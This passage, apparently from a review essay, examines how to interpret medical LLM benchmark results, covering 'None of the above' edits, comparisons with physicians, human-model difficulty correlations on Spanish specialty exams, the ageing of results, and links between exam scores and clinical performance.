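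A larger question set gives a similar result for a stronger model. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a benchmark of 1,373 exam-style questions that all include "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as options. GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the 115 questions where it was correct. It got 94.6% of the questions with a listed answer right, so it wrongly chose "None of the above" on at most 5.4% of them. The model isn't largely avoiding the option out of habit, though it still misses about a quarter of the questions where that option is correct.

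The other way to judge a fall in score is to give doctors both versions of the test and compare their fall with the model's. This comparison is difficult because the same fall in points can be a different relative increase in errors. If a model drops from 95% to 90% and doctors drop from 75% to 70%, both lose five points, but the model makes twice as many errors as before and the doctors make only a fifth more. An evaluator should decide in advance whether to compare points or relative increases in errors, since the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

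The groups also have to be large enough to measure a fall of a few points. Five physicians took the mARC test and two took the Glianorex test, which is too few. Journal polls might be a cheap alternative. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used 33 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on which readers had cast 273,362 votes. On average, 31.2% of the votes went to the correct diagnosis, while GPT-6 Sol solved 82.4% of 34 cases, including those 33. The comparison isn't fair, because readers may have spent only a minute on a case before voting. But if a journal showed an edited case to a random half of its readers, their haste would affect both versions equally, and the difference between the two halves' scores would show how much harder the edit had made the case.

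### Comparing difficulty question by question

Comparing models with people can also show, without any edits to the questions, whether a test measures the same thing in both. If it does, the questions that are hard for people should also be hard for models.

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues checked this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (2026), using the exams that Spain held in January 2026 for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams had 839 valid questions with four options each. The team ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for a total of twelve configurations. The models came out in late 2025, so they are unlikely to have been trained on these exact questions, although examiners reuse topics and the team didn't test for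 contamination.

The best configuration scored 94.8%. On the medical exam, it missed one of 203 questions. Across the four exams, candidates correctly answered 62.5% of the questions they attempted.

For each of 828 questions, the team compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had exactly the same order of difficulty for people and models.

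That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because all twelve configurations were right on 668 of the questions. When nearly every score is perfect, there is little left to correlate. So the team simulated what would happen if the models were simply better candidates. In the simplest version, every question has one difficulty *d*, which comes from the candidates' results, and the models have the same advantage Δ on all of them:

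P(model is right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − Δ)).

With an advantage of 3, for example, a model has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question that half the candidates get right (*d* = 0), and an 83% chance on one that only 20% get right (*d* = 1.4). The team set the advantage so that the simulated models matched the real average and ran the simulation 2,000 times.

| | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
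| Correlation between human and model difficulty | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.66) | 0.40 |
| Questions that most candidates missed and every configuration got right | 51 (40 to 63) | 147 |
| Questions that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations missed | about 0 | 0 |

The models found many questions easy that people found hard, far more than a general advantage would produce, so they were not just better candidates overall. The simulation also gives a zero in the last row, so that zero adds no information about whether models and people differ.

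This doesn't mean that the models took shortcuts. Models remember far more facts than people do, so a model can easily answer a question about a rare side effect that a human candidate never learned. A judge model, whose labels no clinician checked, labelled 59% of GPT-5.2's explanations for its correct answers as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning, which fits that account. On the medical exam, however, reasoning was the more common label.

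The gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may also be partly an artefact. The twelve configurations are variants of four models, and variants tend to make the same mistakes. If the simulation treated them as twelve independent candidates, it would have predicted too high a correlation. It would help to know the correlation between the questions' difficulty for the top 1% of candidates and their difficulty for everyone else. If that is also about 0.40, the models are behaving like very good candidates after all.

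The team looked for one shortcut directly. Someone who always chose the longest option would have scored 34.6%, almost ten points above chance. A program that used eleven surface features, including length, position and words like "always", did no better (34.4%). So the exams contain a cue. But the models scored only 1.6 points higher on the questions that this program solved than on the rest, and that advantage disappeared when the team adjusted for how hard candidates found the questions. A cue in a test is not evidence that a model used it, and a model that scored over 90% without the cue's help had little to gain from it.

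The models' mistakes were also much like the candidates'. When a configuration was wrong, it chose the wrong answer that candidates chose most often 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if it had picked wrong answers in the same proportions as they did.

The study adds a concrete reason why a human pass mark may not apply to models. A model and a person can get the same score with different patterns of strengths.

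### How quickly results age

Bedi and colleagues tested their six models in March and April 2025. Other failures described in this literature come from GPT-3.5 or the first versions of Llama 3. Later studies have repeated the NOTA test, or something like it, on newer models:

| Model | Study | Ordinary questions | NOTA correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bedi and colleagues | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
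| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Cocchieri and colleagues | 94.4% | 72.4% | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Afrasyab | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Afrasyab | 94% | 88% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Afrasyab | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho | 94.6% | 73.9% | 20.7 |

The newer models all lose far fewer points than GPT-4o's 37, so that figure is weak evidence about a product sold in late 2026. But newer models still lose points, and the rows are not strictly comparable. Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that one option might be that the answer was not listed, which makes the test easier. GPT-6 Sol's two scores come from different questions, and those with no correct answer may have been harder in other ways.

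Afrasyab's sample is also small enough for noise to matter. When only the order of the options changed, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same as before, but GPT-5.5 rose from 94% to 98%. GPT-5.5's fall is therefore six points from its original score or ten from its score with shuffled options. Gemini's loss of two questions could easily be due to chance.

Other weaknesses have faded faster. Strong models caught up with the physicians on mARC in about a year. DiagnosisArena, which collected published cases and removed those that models solved easily, reported a score of 61.9% for OpenAI's o1. GPT-6 Sol scored 82.4% on the 915 public cases. Some of that gain may come from the cases having been public.

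Models have barely improved at saying when a question can't be answered. MetaMedQA contains 162 questions that nobody can answer, for instance because they are malformed, and the right choice is "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it 8.6% of the time. This may be less alarming than it seems, because a student who loses nothing by guessing would rarely admit ignorance either. Deducting marks for wrong answers, as the Spanish exams do, would show whether the model can't recognise such questions or guesses only because there is no penalty.

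An old result shows that a test can detect a problem, so the test is worth repeating. But the version of the system a hospital is about to buy may not have the same problem. Finding out requires running the test on that version, preferably with questions written after its release.

### From test scores to patients

A fall in score that passes all these checks is still a result on exam questions. It matters for care only if results on such tests are linked to what happens to patients, and the evidence for that link is thin even for ordinary exam scores.

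*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure how closely benchmark scores track performance on clinical tasks. Kim and Yoon collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies. MedQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with clinical performance, the highest of any benchmark. The correlation was stronger for diagnosis and treatment than for talking to patients or extracting information from records.

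The 0.59 correlation overstates what is known, because most of the "clinical performance" was also measured with tests. Written cases, quizzes and board exams made up 78% of the results, and 66% were multiple-choice. The average task also compared fewer than four models, so each correlation is based on very few data points. And Kim and Yoon had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them.

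In their figures, clinical performance also correlated at 0.54 with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and at 0.52 with HumanEval, a test of computer programming. Psychologists expect a valid test to correlate more strongly with what it is supposed to measure than with other things, a property called discriminant validity. If school maths predicts clinical results nearly as well as a medical exam does, most of the correlation probably arises because newer and larger models are better at everything.

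Studies that use real records give less favourable results. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between MedQA scores and accuracy on matched hospital notes as modest, but the seven models in their table give a correlation of about −0.06, which is practically none. The model with the highest exam score was right on 36% of the records, fewer than Llama 3, which had one of the lowest exam scores. These results don't support a link, though seven old models can't rule one out.

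Medical Economics (2026) reports a similar gap on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text. The best model scored 44.8%, although it reached 92 on standardised medical exams. Because 44.8% is an average score, it doesn't show that the model could handle fewer than half of the tasks, as the article concludes. Without a score for clinicians, we also can't tell how much of the gap comes from harder tasks and stricter marking.

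Even with real data, someone must judge what counts as a good answer. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) tested nine models on 37 benchmarks, covering work such as writing notes, answering patients and scheduling. Models did best at communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89 out of 1) and worst at administration (0.53 to 0.63), a difference that an exam score would not show. But when clinicians rated a sample of the free-text answers, their agreement with each other was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which limits how well any test can predict clinical quality.

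An exam also leaves out much of a doctor's work. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) mentions taking a history, examining the patient and deciding with incomplete information. A system could use no shortcuts on written cases and still be poor at gathering the information those cases provide.

The tests for shortcuts have even less support than the exams. None of the studies described here has checked whether a system that loses more marks on edited questions makes more mistakes with patients. A model that ignores a decisive scan in a vignette will probably sometimes ignore one in a clinic, but nobody has measured how often. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a checklist that gives medical benchmarks 0 to 2 points for evidence of a correlation with clinical performance. A small clinical validation is enough for both points, but most of the tests in this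 literature would not get them.

The hospital records that Alaa and colleagues matched to exam questions suggest how to fill this gap. An evaluator could add an edited version of each question and compare two groups:

- P(right on the record | right on both versions)
- P(right on the record | right on the original only)

Suppose we compare a model's error rate on patients matched to questions it got wrong only after editing with its error rate on patients matched to questions it got right both times. If the first rate is clearly higher, the edited questions help predict how the model handles patients in a way the exam score does not. If the two rates are about equal, the edited questions measure only how well the model copes with edits. The comparison would need to allow for difficulty, because questions that a model gets right twice are easier on average, and their matched patients may be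 easier too.

### Matching results to conclusions

The table assumes that a difference is larger than the variation between reruns and that clinicians have checked the edited questions.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats chance when it sees only the options | The options help to identify the answer, or the model remembers them | The model relies on the options when it can also read the case |
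| The score falls when NOTA replaces the correct option, with no control | The model did better when an acceptable answer was listed | The model cannot reason about the case |
| The model chooses NOTA often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong | The model can reject a list of wrong answers | The model would have thought of the right answer itself |
| The score stays high without the image | Many of the questions don't need the image | The model ignores images when it has them |
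| Irrelevant edits change no more answers than reruns do | The model is stable under those edits | The model uses the evidence in the case |
| Irrelevant edits change the model's answers but not doctors' | Something without medical meaning affects the model | The model fails equally often in ordinary use |
| The model is right both before and after an edit that changes the answer | The model responded to the fact that changed | The model weighs every other finding correctly |
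| The model keeps its old answer after such an edit, and doctors don't | The model missed or underrated the new evidence | The model had memorised the question |
| An attacker model finds a failure after many attempts | Some wording makes the model fail | Patients will often use such a wording |
| The explanation contains the expert's steps | The model can produce a sound argument | The argument led to the answer |
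| Damaging the written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged | The model did not need the damaged text | The model used a shortcut |
| People and models find different questions hard | A human pass mark needs new evidence before anyone applies it to models | The model's correct answers come from shortcuts |
| An old model fails and a new one passes the same public test | The old result does not describe the new model | The new model has overcome the weakness, unless it also passes on unseen questions |
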